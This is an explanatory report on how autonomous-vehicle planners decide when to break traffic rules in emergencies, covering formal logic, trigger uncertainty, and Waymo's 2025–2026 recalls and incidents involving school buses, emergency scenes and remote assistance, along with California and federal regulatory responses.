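The planner is always in one of four conditions. In the table, the hazard is whoever or whatever has entered an envelope or is about to.

| Condition | When it applies | What the planner may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The software predicts no breach of the duty-of-care envelope | Ride comfort |
| Imminent duty-of-care violation | The hazard breaches the duty-of-care envelope, but the software predicts no collision | The proper distance to the hazard, for a reasonable time |
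| Imminent collision | The software predicts that the hazard will enter the collision envelope | A traffic rule, if no lawful trajectory avoids the collision |
| Faulted state | A failure limits what the car knows about its surroundings | Whatever it could give up just before the failure |

When a collision is imminent, the planner first searches for a lawful trajectory that keeps everyone at the proper distance. If there is none, it accepts a lawful one that comes too close to the hazard but still misses it. It breaks a traffic rule only if no lawful trajectory avoids the collision. If breaking a rule wouldn't avoid it either, the planner brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the impact, still without involving anyone else.

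The faulted state matters because a failed sensor can look like the end of an emergency. If the cameras fail while a pedestrian is in front of the car, the software has to assume the pedestrian is still there.

Suppose the car in D'Amato and colleagues' example is travelling at 15 metres per second on a road with a double yellow line, and the pedestrian is 12 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 14 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at almost 6 metres per second. If the opposite lane is empty and the car can steer round in time, all the conditions of Principle 1 hold, so the car crosses the line and then returns to its lane. If an oncoming car would be inside the duty-of-care envelope, the exception does not apply. The car then stays in its lane, brakes fully, and steers as far from the pedestrian as the lane allows.

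### The exit condition

Under the exit condition, the planner may break a rule only if its plan ends with the car back within the traffic code or in a safe state. A queue of stationary traffic beyond the pedestrian might leave no gap for the car to return to. A planner that looks three seconds ahead at 15 metres per second covers only 45 metres and may miss the queue. Its plan would end in the wrong lane and so fail the exit condition.

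The condition can fail when the car replans many times a second. Each new plan ends a little later than the one before, so the car can keep planning to return by the end of the plan without ever doing so. A developer can prevent this by fixing the deadline when the exception switches on and keeping it across plans. If the car can't meet the deadline, it should head for a safe state instead of renewing the exception.

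The way a planner measures violations can also hide a car's failure to return to its lane. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider a car passing a broken-down vehicle. A common measure records only the farthest the car strays over the lane boundary, so a car that returns to its lane scores the same as one that strays equally far and stays out.

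Their measure adds the size of the violation at each moment to a penalty that grows with the time the car has already spent in violation. The score is the largest of these totals. Suppose the plan lasts ten seconds, the penalty reaches 2 if the violation lasts the whole plan, and the car is 1.5 metres over the boundary throughout the violation. Three seconds outside the lane score 1.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.1, and eight seconds score 3.1. The measure therefore favours an early return but doesn't set a deadline.

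Halder and colleagues also want a safety operator or an automated checker to approve intentional violations. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. No person could approve a swerve in under a second, so the checker would have to be software when a collision is imminent.

### How parameters open or close an escape route

D'Amato and colleagues leave the exact size of the duty-of-care envelope to the developer. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's safety model, gives formulas for a similar distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives the safe following distance from a worst case in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard.

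Let the rear car travel at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may still be accelerating at $a$, so it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_r$ and needs another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ to stop. The front car, braking at $b_f$, stops after $v_f^2/2b_f$. The gap has to make up the difference:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

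or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the model assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks until both stand still.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 7.9 metres before it brakes, and the front car needs 14.1 metres to stop.

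| Assumed rear braking | Rear car's braking distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 34.0 m | 27.8 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22.7 m | 16.5 m |

For comparison, a German rule of thumb that Manas and colleagues cite, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 27 metres at this speed.

These assumptions can decide whether an emergency exception is available. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road with two lanes in the same direction and a solid line between them, and another car is 20 metres behind in the next lane. If the developer assumes that the other driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared, swerving would put that driver inside the envelope, so the car must not swerve. If the assumed braking is 6 metres per second squared, the car may swerve. But a human driver usually responds more slowly than a computer. With a response time of one second, the safe gap at 6 metres per second squared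 rises to 29.4 metres, so the car again must not swerve.

Oncoming traffic requires much more room, because both cars must be able to stop before they meet. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side to brake harder than the one on the correct side. If the first brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the second at 4, with the other values unchanged, the safe distance is about 72 metres. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away when the self-driving car crosses the line to avoid a pedestrian, and the swerve takes 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 45 metres and the self-driving car returns to its lane with 15 metres to spare. A planner that required the full 72 metres would have rejected this swerve and hit the pedestrian.

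D'Amato and colleagues warn against an overcautious envelope because of this danger. They consider the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety following distance considerably larger than the legal duty of care requires, because Mobileye designed it to guarantee no collision. A developer could use the larger distance in ordinary driving and judge an escape by a smaller one that still satisfies the duty of care.

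Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise the same tension in their parameters. If the rear car has to allow for the front car braking infinitely hard, it must treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic can't flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the parameter values, since those values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

The model also defines when the emergency response starts and ends. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within the response time, at no less than the set rate, and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. It may not move off while the distance remains unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof that cars following the model's rules for driving in a straight line do not collide, and a method for turning the model into code that keeps this guarantee. The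 guarantee depends on the assumed values, so it fails if the front car brakes harder than the model allows for.

### One rule and its exception in two logics

Distance formulas specify only part of an exception. The developer also has to state how the conditions combine, and can use formal logic to do this without the ambiguity of ordinary language.

Temporal logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". A ban on crossing a solid line is $G\,\neg\text{cross}$: at every moment, the car is not over the line. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, write rules in the form "always, if the premise holds, so does the conclusion", and put each exception into the premise as a negated condition. An exception for a blocked lane then becomes

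$$G\big(\neg(\text{blocked} \wedge \text{clear}) \rightarrow \neg\text{cross}\big).$$

The car stays behind the line unless its lane is blocked and the opposite lane is clear. The definition of "blocked" has to remain true until the car has passed the van. Otherwise the exception ends while the car is alongside the van.

Versions of temporal logic that measure time can also express the exit condition:

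$$G\big(\text{cross} \rightarrow F_{[0,6]}\,G_{[0,3]}\,\neg\text{cross}\big).$$

Whenever the car is over the line, it must return within six seconds and then stay in its lane for at least three. Without the three-second minimum, a car could satisfy the formula by touching its own lane for an instant and crossing again.

Defeasible logic keeps the rule and the exception apart and states which one wins:

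$$\begin{aligned} r_1 &: \ \Rightarrow [\text{Forbidden}]\ \text{cross} \\ r_2 &: \ \text{blocked},\ \text{clear} \Rightarrow [\text{Permitted}]\ \text{cross} \\ &\quad\ r_2 > r_1 \end{aligned}$$

If the software can't establish that the lane is blocked and the opposite lane is clear, $r_2$ does not apply and the ban stands. If the developer leaves out the last line, the two rules contradict each other and no conclusion follows. This layout resembles that of statutes and lets a developer add an exception without rewriting the original rule. Temporal logic is better suited to deadlines and to checking a recorded drive moment by moment. Manas and colleagues describe a system that combines temporal logic with layered exceptions, so it can log a line crossing as justified instead of only as a violation.

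Bhuiyan and colleagues translated Queensland's overtaking rules into defeasible logic (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). One rule bans overtaking to the left of a vehicle, with several exceptions. One allows it if the vehicle is stationary and the driver can pass safely on the left. The published translation instead requires that the driver can pass safely in a marked lane, a condition the law attaches to a different exception. A car that followed the translation could not use this exception on a road without lane markings, although a human driver could. An inspector should therefore compare each formal exception with the legal text word by word.

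The words inside a logical formula also need definitions. German law lets drivers pass on the right in dense traffic but doesn't give a figure for "dense". Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres, so the exception doesn't apply to a car with seven around it. People building the same system may also understand a word differently. In the same proceedings, Westhofen and colleagues give an example in which engineers train perception with a definition of "vehicle" that doesn't match the lawyers', and the car then keeps too little distance from rail vehicles.

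Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their translation on 40 overtaking manoeuvres. Drivers and experts agreed with its classification of manoeuvres as legal or illegal in 84% of the clear cases on average, but in only 59% of the cases placed close to a threshold. A formal trigger always gives a definite answer, even when people disagree about the right one.

### Acting on an uncertain trigger

Software can only estimate whether a trigger condition is true, and emergencies are so rare that even a good detector is usually wrong when it reports one. Suppose true emergencies occur once in 10,000 moments. A detector recognises 99% of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary moments. In a million moments, there are 100 emergencies, of which it detects 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. When the detector fires, the probability of a real emergency is

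$$\frac{99}{99 + 1000} \approx 9\%.$$

It can still be right to act on that. Let $B$ be the benefit of using the exception in a real emergency, compared with the best lawful manoeuvre, and let $C$ be the cost of using it when there is none. If $p$ is the probability that the emergency is real, acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

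Suppose that avoiding a pedestrian has a benefit of 50 and a needless swerve into an empty lane has a penalty of 1. The car should then swerve when the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, so a probability of 9% is enough. If the exception lets the car run a red light, a false activation could cause a crash. With a penalty of 10 and the same benefit, the threshold rises to about 17%, and 9% is no longer enough. A single confidence threshold for all exceptions would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

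The result also depends on what counts as a moment. For a car that makes ten plans a second, one emergency in 10,000 moments means one every 17 minutes, which is far too often. If emergencies occur once in 10 million moments, or about every 280 hours of driving, only 0.01% of the same detector's alarms are correct, and even the swerve fails the test. To bring that share back to 9%, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one in a million moments.

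Waiting for a second detection helps if the errors are independent. In the original example, two detections in a row would raise the probability from 9% to 99%. But errors in successive camera images are rarely independent, because a shadow that looks like a child in one image will probably look like a child in the next. The car also keeps moving while it waits. At 15 metres per second, it travels 1.5 metres every tenth of a second, and it has little distance to spare if a pedestrian is 12 metres away. A second kind of sensor gives better confirmation than a second image from the same camera.

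### Flickering and faked triggers

A trigger can also switch on and off repeatedly. *PaniCar* (2025) reports that flashing emergency lights make object detectors' confidence in a detected car fluctuate widely. In recordings from driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone, confidence fell below 0.4 while the lights were on. If an exception depends on a confidence above 0.5, the car could start a manoeuvre, abandon it and start again within seconds. A half-finished swerve may be more dangerous than staying in the lane or completing the swerve.

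Engineers commonly use two thresholds to keep an exception from switching on and off rapidly. The exception might switch on when the trigger value rises above 0.6 and off only when it falls below 0.3, so a dip to 0.4 leaves it on. This can keep the exception active after the emergency ends, which makes a fixed deadline more important. The developer could also have the car finish a short manoeuvre, such as a swerve, unless a new hazard appears.

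A false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary streets does not account for faked triggers. Someone can play a recorded siren to cause a false alarm at a time and place of their choosing. A developer can require independent evidence, such as flashing lights in the direction of the sound, but an attacker may be able to fake that too. Limiting what the exception permits is safer. If a siren only lets the car edge over a line at walking pace into space its sensors show to be clear, an attacker gains little by faking one.

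### Impatience as a trigger

Not every proposed trigger involves danger. The supervisor in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, which scores the car's driving for a policymaker, a cyclist and the driver, orders a new plan when any score falls below 0.7 out of 1. The driver's score starts to fall after the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist:

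$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(t - 10)},$$

where $t$ is the time spent following, in seconds. The cyclist's comfort score starts to fall after five seconds with the car less than 8 metres away.

In simulation, the ordinary planner followed a slow cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The planner can lower the penalty for entering forbidden areas when it replans, and the car crossed into the opposite lane, overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. All the scores returned to 1 once the car was back in its lane.

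The ten seconds of tolerated waiting largely determine when the car breaks the rule, so an inspector should ask where that number came from. The 0.7 threshold matters less. By the formula, the driver's score falls to 0.7 after 11.8 seconds and to 0.5 after 13.5, so lowering the threshold to 0.5 would delay the manoeuvre by less than two seconds. The researchers based their values on studies of drivers and cyclists, but they treat the choice of threshold as unresolved because a low one delays intervention and a high one causes constant replanning.

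The supervisor could also interrupt the manoeuvre it triggered. Once the car is about 1.8 metres over the centre line, the policymaker's score falls below 0.7, and the published rule then triggers another new plan while the car is still overtaking. The framework detects when a plan conflicts with someone's reasons, but it doesn't determine whose reasons should prevail. Its thresholds also don't capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or the view over a hill.

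Under D'Amato and colleagues' principles, this trigger would be too broad to justify breaking an explicit rule, because a delayed driver faces no imminent collision. The supervisor could still have the planner search for a lawful way past, or alert a developer that a rule regularly leaves cars stuck behind cyclists.

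## Handling ambulances, emergency scenes and instructions from people

A planner that swerves for a pedestrian decides within about a second, using only what the car's sensors detect. It has more time when an ambulance comes up behind the car or an officer waves traffic through a red light, but it must also work out what other people want the car to do, which driverless cars have often got wrong.

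On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use the term when a design can't cope with a situation even though nothing has broken, so the developer has to change what the car does.

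The agency said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, but such meetings leave little public record. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to comment on the letter and that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the pattern. Waymo's recall filings are the best public evidence of what it has changed.

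### From detection to departure

At an emergency scene, a car has to detect what is happening, recognise who has authority, and decide whether to yield, stop, reverse or leave. It may also have to disobey a traffic signal or lane rule because someone tells it to.

A car can fail to respond to a scene even when its sensors work. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that on 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the priorities were wrong, the cars may still have detected every cone. Waymo changed both the recognition and the priorities, and made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

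Authority is harder to recognise, because a police officer, a roadworker and a bystander can all raise a hand in the same way. The car also has to remember an instruction when it can no longer see the person who gave it. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand and signalled a Waymo car to stop, which it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) takes this account from Waymo's recall filing.

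A developer can write the missing rule in temporal logic:

$$G\big(\text{told to stop} \rightarrow (\neg\text{move}\ W\ \text{released})\big).$$

Here $a\,W\,b$ means that $a$ holds until $b$ happens, and holds forever if $b$ never does. The result depends on the definition of "released". If losing sight of the officer counts as a release, the rule permits the crash of 8 May. If only a wave forward counts, the car will keep waiting when the officer leaves without giving one. The developer therefore needs another way to end the instruction, such as a person who checks the cameras and confirms that the officer has left.

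Police can also give an instruction without a gesture. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held traffic behind their patrol cars on Interstate 280 while they cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo car looked for a way around the stopped line and edged towards a gap, which officers closed with a patrol car. From outside, this looks like the manoeuvre for passing a double-parked van. Any exception for a blocked lane has to exclude lanes that the police have blocked on purpose.

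Once the car knows that an ambulance needs to pass, stopping where it is may be the worst choice. Suppose parked vehicles leave 6 metres clear on a one-way street. Including mirrors, the driverless car is 2.1 metres wide and the ambulance is 2.6 metres wide. If the car stops in the middle, it leaves 1.95 metres on each side and the ambulance can't get through. If it first moves to within 0.3 metres of the parked vehicles on one side, it leaves 3.6 metres on the other, which is enough.

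On a street with 4.5 metres clear, moving over leaves the ambulance 2.1 metres, so the car has to drive on until the street widens. The car can't reverse with the ambulance behind it, though reversing can help a car that has driven forwards into an emergency scene.

If the car reaches a red light before the street widens, it must either hold up the ambulance or run the light. In countries such as the Netherlands, where an officer's instructions outrank signals, the car may go through if an officer waves it on. The planner should apply that permission only to the red light, because the officer has not told the car to ignore a pedestrian in the crosswalk. If no officer is there, the car cannot rely on D'Amato and colleagues' emergency exception, because no collision is imminent. The developer needs a separate exception for emergency vehicles, with its own limits on speed and clearance.

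### Blocked ambulances and lost improvements

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger stood across the street for about a minute while an ambulance tried to pass, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The ambulance took another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving, and that local officials thought the encounter had not significantly hindered the response.

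The ambulance had another route, and an officer was free to move the car. The same failure in a dead-end street could have caused a much longer delay. Firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars blocking the emergency corridor between 2:10 and 2:30 a.m., according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* (2026), so the failure was probably not isolated that night. Waymo decided not to attend a public meeting in Austin about the blocked ambulance, saying it had already answered officials' questions in private.

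Moving a car by hand takes a responder away from other work. A TechCrunch investigation, summarised in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which responders had to take physical control of a Waymo car. In June, an officer moved another Waymo car that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) describes a standoff on 14 September between an empty Waymo car and an Austin fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway.

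Officials in San Francisco and Austin have also reported that earlier improvements disappeared. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told NHTSA in a private meeting that responders were seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* repeats the remark from a Wired article and reports that a caller to Waymo's emergency hotline once waited 53 minutes to reach a person. Jalopnik wrongly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so its smaller details need some caution.

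Waymo's school-bus recall shows that updating one part of the software can make the car worse at something it used to do correctly.

### An exception that overrode the school-bus rule

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The feature makes sense in ordinary traffic, where a car may have to get out of a bus's way.

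In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained how the rule against impeding priority vehicles conflicted with the rule on stopped school buses. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus. The software then sometimes calculated that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out, so the rule against impeding had in effect outranked the rule on stopped buses.

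The feature had not caused this problem before the software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions caused it to classify the car as being in the way. An auditor who compared the rules and their order before and after the update might therefore have found no difference, because the update changed the information that triggered the exception.

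Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Its engineers identified the cause in October. By 17 November, all affected cars had a software fix that stopped them from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, and none of the cases involved a collision.

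The violations continued after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 cases by late January and Atlanta's schools nine. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

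At least two explanations remain. The fix may not have removed the fault, or other faults may cause the same violation. The second explanation is certainly true of one case, in which a person gave the car wrong information.

Waymo's recalls over the following year also concerned road closures and officers' signals.

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Software fix completed |
|---|---|---|---|
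| 25E084, December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop arm out or lights flashing | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 |
| 26E035, July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Not at the time of filing |
| 26E087, November 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer | 4,488 | 6 November 2026 |

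Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the construction-zone fix. AutoSpies counts eight such incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways and that the company stopped freeway driving across the country. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

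### Permission from a distance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car advice or permission without steering it. Developers can then leave some exceptions to human judgement instead of defining every trigger in advance.

Companies differ in what they let the helper authorise. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers about their practices. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, answered that its helpers supply only information and advice, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility's reply comes closer to describing an exception. Its helpers can approve a choice proposed by the vehicle that may take it outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, but the onboard system must still validate the choice and can reject, adjust or delay it.

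Waymo's remote workers respond when a car requests help. A separate team in the United States could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote workers can take control and drive the car at up to 10 mph.

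Helpers can also be useful after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a helper in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026).

The companies' published delays cover only part of the wait. A signal's average one-way travel time between car and helper ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. For Waymo, it was 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The helper then has to look at the scene, understand it and answer. Markey asked in his letter how long a person takes to start working on a request, and Aurora gave no figure in its reply. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene.

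During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the main delay came from the number of requests for help. Particle News reports that Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at a time. If 1,000 cars sent a request at once and each answer took 20 seconds, the last car would wait about five minutes, even if no other city needed help. Most cars would then reach another dark signal and might ask again.

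Jalopnik reports that the outage stranded more than 1,000 Waymo cars. Most moved after a few minutes, but responders had to remove 60 by hand, and calls about stationary cars tied up emergency lines. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet. It also began giving the cars information about regional outages so they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

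This replaces some human confirmations with a district-wide trigger. It removes the queue, but a wrong or late report could affect every car in the district. A sound design would also require each car's cameras to confirm that the signal ahead is dark.

A car can also lose its connection or get no answer. Aurora's trucks then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Several other companies told Markey that their vehicles seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside. Pulling over works only if the car has somewhere to do it.

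### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to collect pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The road has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no central divider. The weather was clear.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus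 while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The cause differed from the one in the recall, where the software had incorrectly classified the car as being in another vehicle's way. In this case, the car stopped correctly and sent a sensible query, but the answer it received was wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined why.

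Neither of the two possible explanations in Markey's report fits well. One is that the helper lacked an American driving licence, but the helper was in Michigan, and the Waymo helpers who may hold only a local licence are overseas. The other is that a slow connection delivered old images, but a delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter because the stop arms stayed out throughout. The helper may have misread the images or seen too little of the bus.

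All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this case shows the limit of that assurance. The helper wrongly reported that the bus's signals were off, rather than telling the car to break a rule. If the signals had been off, driving on would have been legal. A collision check could have approved the path as long as no child was in it. The software could have caught the mistake only by giving its own reading of the signals more weight than the helper's answer, and it had requested help because its confidence in that reading was low.

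A developer can decide in advance how much one answer should count. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70%, and helpers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After one "No", the chance is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 11\%.$$

If passing a loading bus is 50 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is loading exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. One "No" is therefore not enough for the car to go. A second "No" from a helper who has not seen the first answer would be enough, because it would lower the chance to 0.6%. Both helpers might misread the same poor image, so the second should see a different camera view or a later image.

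Developers should require a second answer only for exceptions that could injure someone. An answer that keeps the car waiting doesn't need one, because a mistake would only cause a delay. Requiring two answers for every question would have doubled the demand on helpers during the power cut.

In March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, but acknowledged that remote helpers may be an important backup. The NTSB has also investigated later events, including one on 25 March in which a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

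### California's emergency orders and the federal bill

California's new rules require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, and annually update plans for working with them. The California DMV announced the rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some provisions taking effect later.

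Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials have also been able to send a company an emergency geofencing message, an electronic order that marks an area its cars must leave or avoid. According to a summary by the California Legislature (2026), the company has two minutes after receiving the message to direct its fleet to comply. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car may take longer to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the official sets how long the order lasts and may extend it, so the exception has a clear end.

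With these orders, the car does not have to recognise the scene or work out who is in charge. They suit fires and police operations that last an hour, but are too slow for an ambulance already behind the car. In Austin, the officer moved the car within the time a company would have been allowed for sending its instruction. The only way out of the closed area may also cross a solid line, so a car inside it still needs an exception that lets it leave.

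Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The notice states the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. According to Centrum.cz, the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if there was a risk of injury. The notice carries no fine and does not establish guilt, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area.

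Philip Koopman told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the consequences of the record are what matter. Counting notices without considering the circumstances could also discourage good exceptions. If a car edges over a solid line to let an ambulance through, an officer who sees only the crossing might write the same notice as for careless driving. The DMV should therefore ask the company which exception was active before counting the notice against it.

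Another California law, Senate Bill 1246, takes effect in July 2028. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that it creates local penalties for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. The Austin ambulance was blocked for far less time than that. The law also requires local technicians who can help at the scene, which may help more because police officers might no longer have to move the cars themselves. Remote human drivers must be in the United States and hold American licences, but this would not have prevented the wrong answer from Michigan.

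Representative Kevin Mullin proposed similar duties nationwide. *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026) describes a 24-hour hotline for public officials, a national process for closing areas to driverless cars, and minimum standards that NHTSA would develop. Companies would also have to submit an emergency response guide and a rescue sheet in an international format, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bill, H.R. 10033, was introduced on 3 August and went to two House committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10033 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026).

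A common format would help fire crews who may meet several companies' vehicles in one shift. But most of these measures concern communication between people, so the planner still has to handle the first minute, before anyone has called the company.

### Why crash averages do not settle the matter

Waymo argues that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers would. Adie Tomer, who studies transport at the Brookings Institution, told the Texas Tribune that driverless cars' fatality rate is already much lower. In the Santa Monica crash, for example, Blad reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy.

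These figures are compatible with emergency failures, because a car that delays an ambulance without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count. A lower crash rate is also weak evidence of how the cars behave in rare scenes, because those scenes account for so few miles that a serious weakness in them would barely change the average.

Even for one kind of scene, comparing violation counts requires knowing how often each group of drivers encounters it. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo said it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. The school district ticketed Waymo 25 times between August 2025 and early March 2026, or about 35 times in a school year at that pace. Waymo's cars had a lower violation rate than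 human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.35% of the traffic that met stopped buses. If the district's campaign had halved the number of human violations, the threshold would be 0.7%. Waymo did not give the actual share in its statement.

The comparison with humans may well favour Waymo. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. But human drivers make mistakes separately, and Travis Pickford of the school district's police told the Texas Tribune that drivers tend not to reoffend once ticketed. A software fault affects every car running the same release until the company fixes it.

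The average helps a city decide whether to allow driverless cars at all, but a developer that knows about a fault has to compare its present fleet with the same fleet after a repair. Waymo did not have to give up any of its advantage in avoiding crashes to change the school-bus priority.

Average crash rates matter when officials consider suspending a service during repairs. If passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, a long suspension could cause more injuries than it prevents. The Austin school district asked only for a pause during the hours when its buses were running. Waymo refused, although such a short pause would have lost little of the general safety benefit and kept the cars out of the situation they were handling badly.

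Better data would make such decisions easier. California now requires companies to report mileage, hard braking and vehicle immobilisations, so officials can calculate how often cars get stuck per million miles. Austin's public dashboard had recorded 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including collisions, blocked traffic and ignored police directions. Neither source measures how long emergency crews were delayed. Cities could estimate those delays by matching the cars' positions with ambulance and fire dispatch records.

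## Testing whether the exception works

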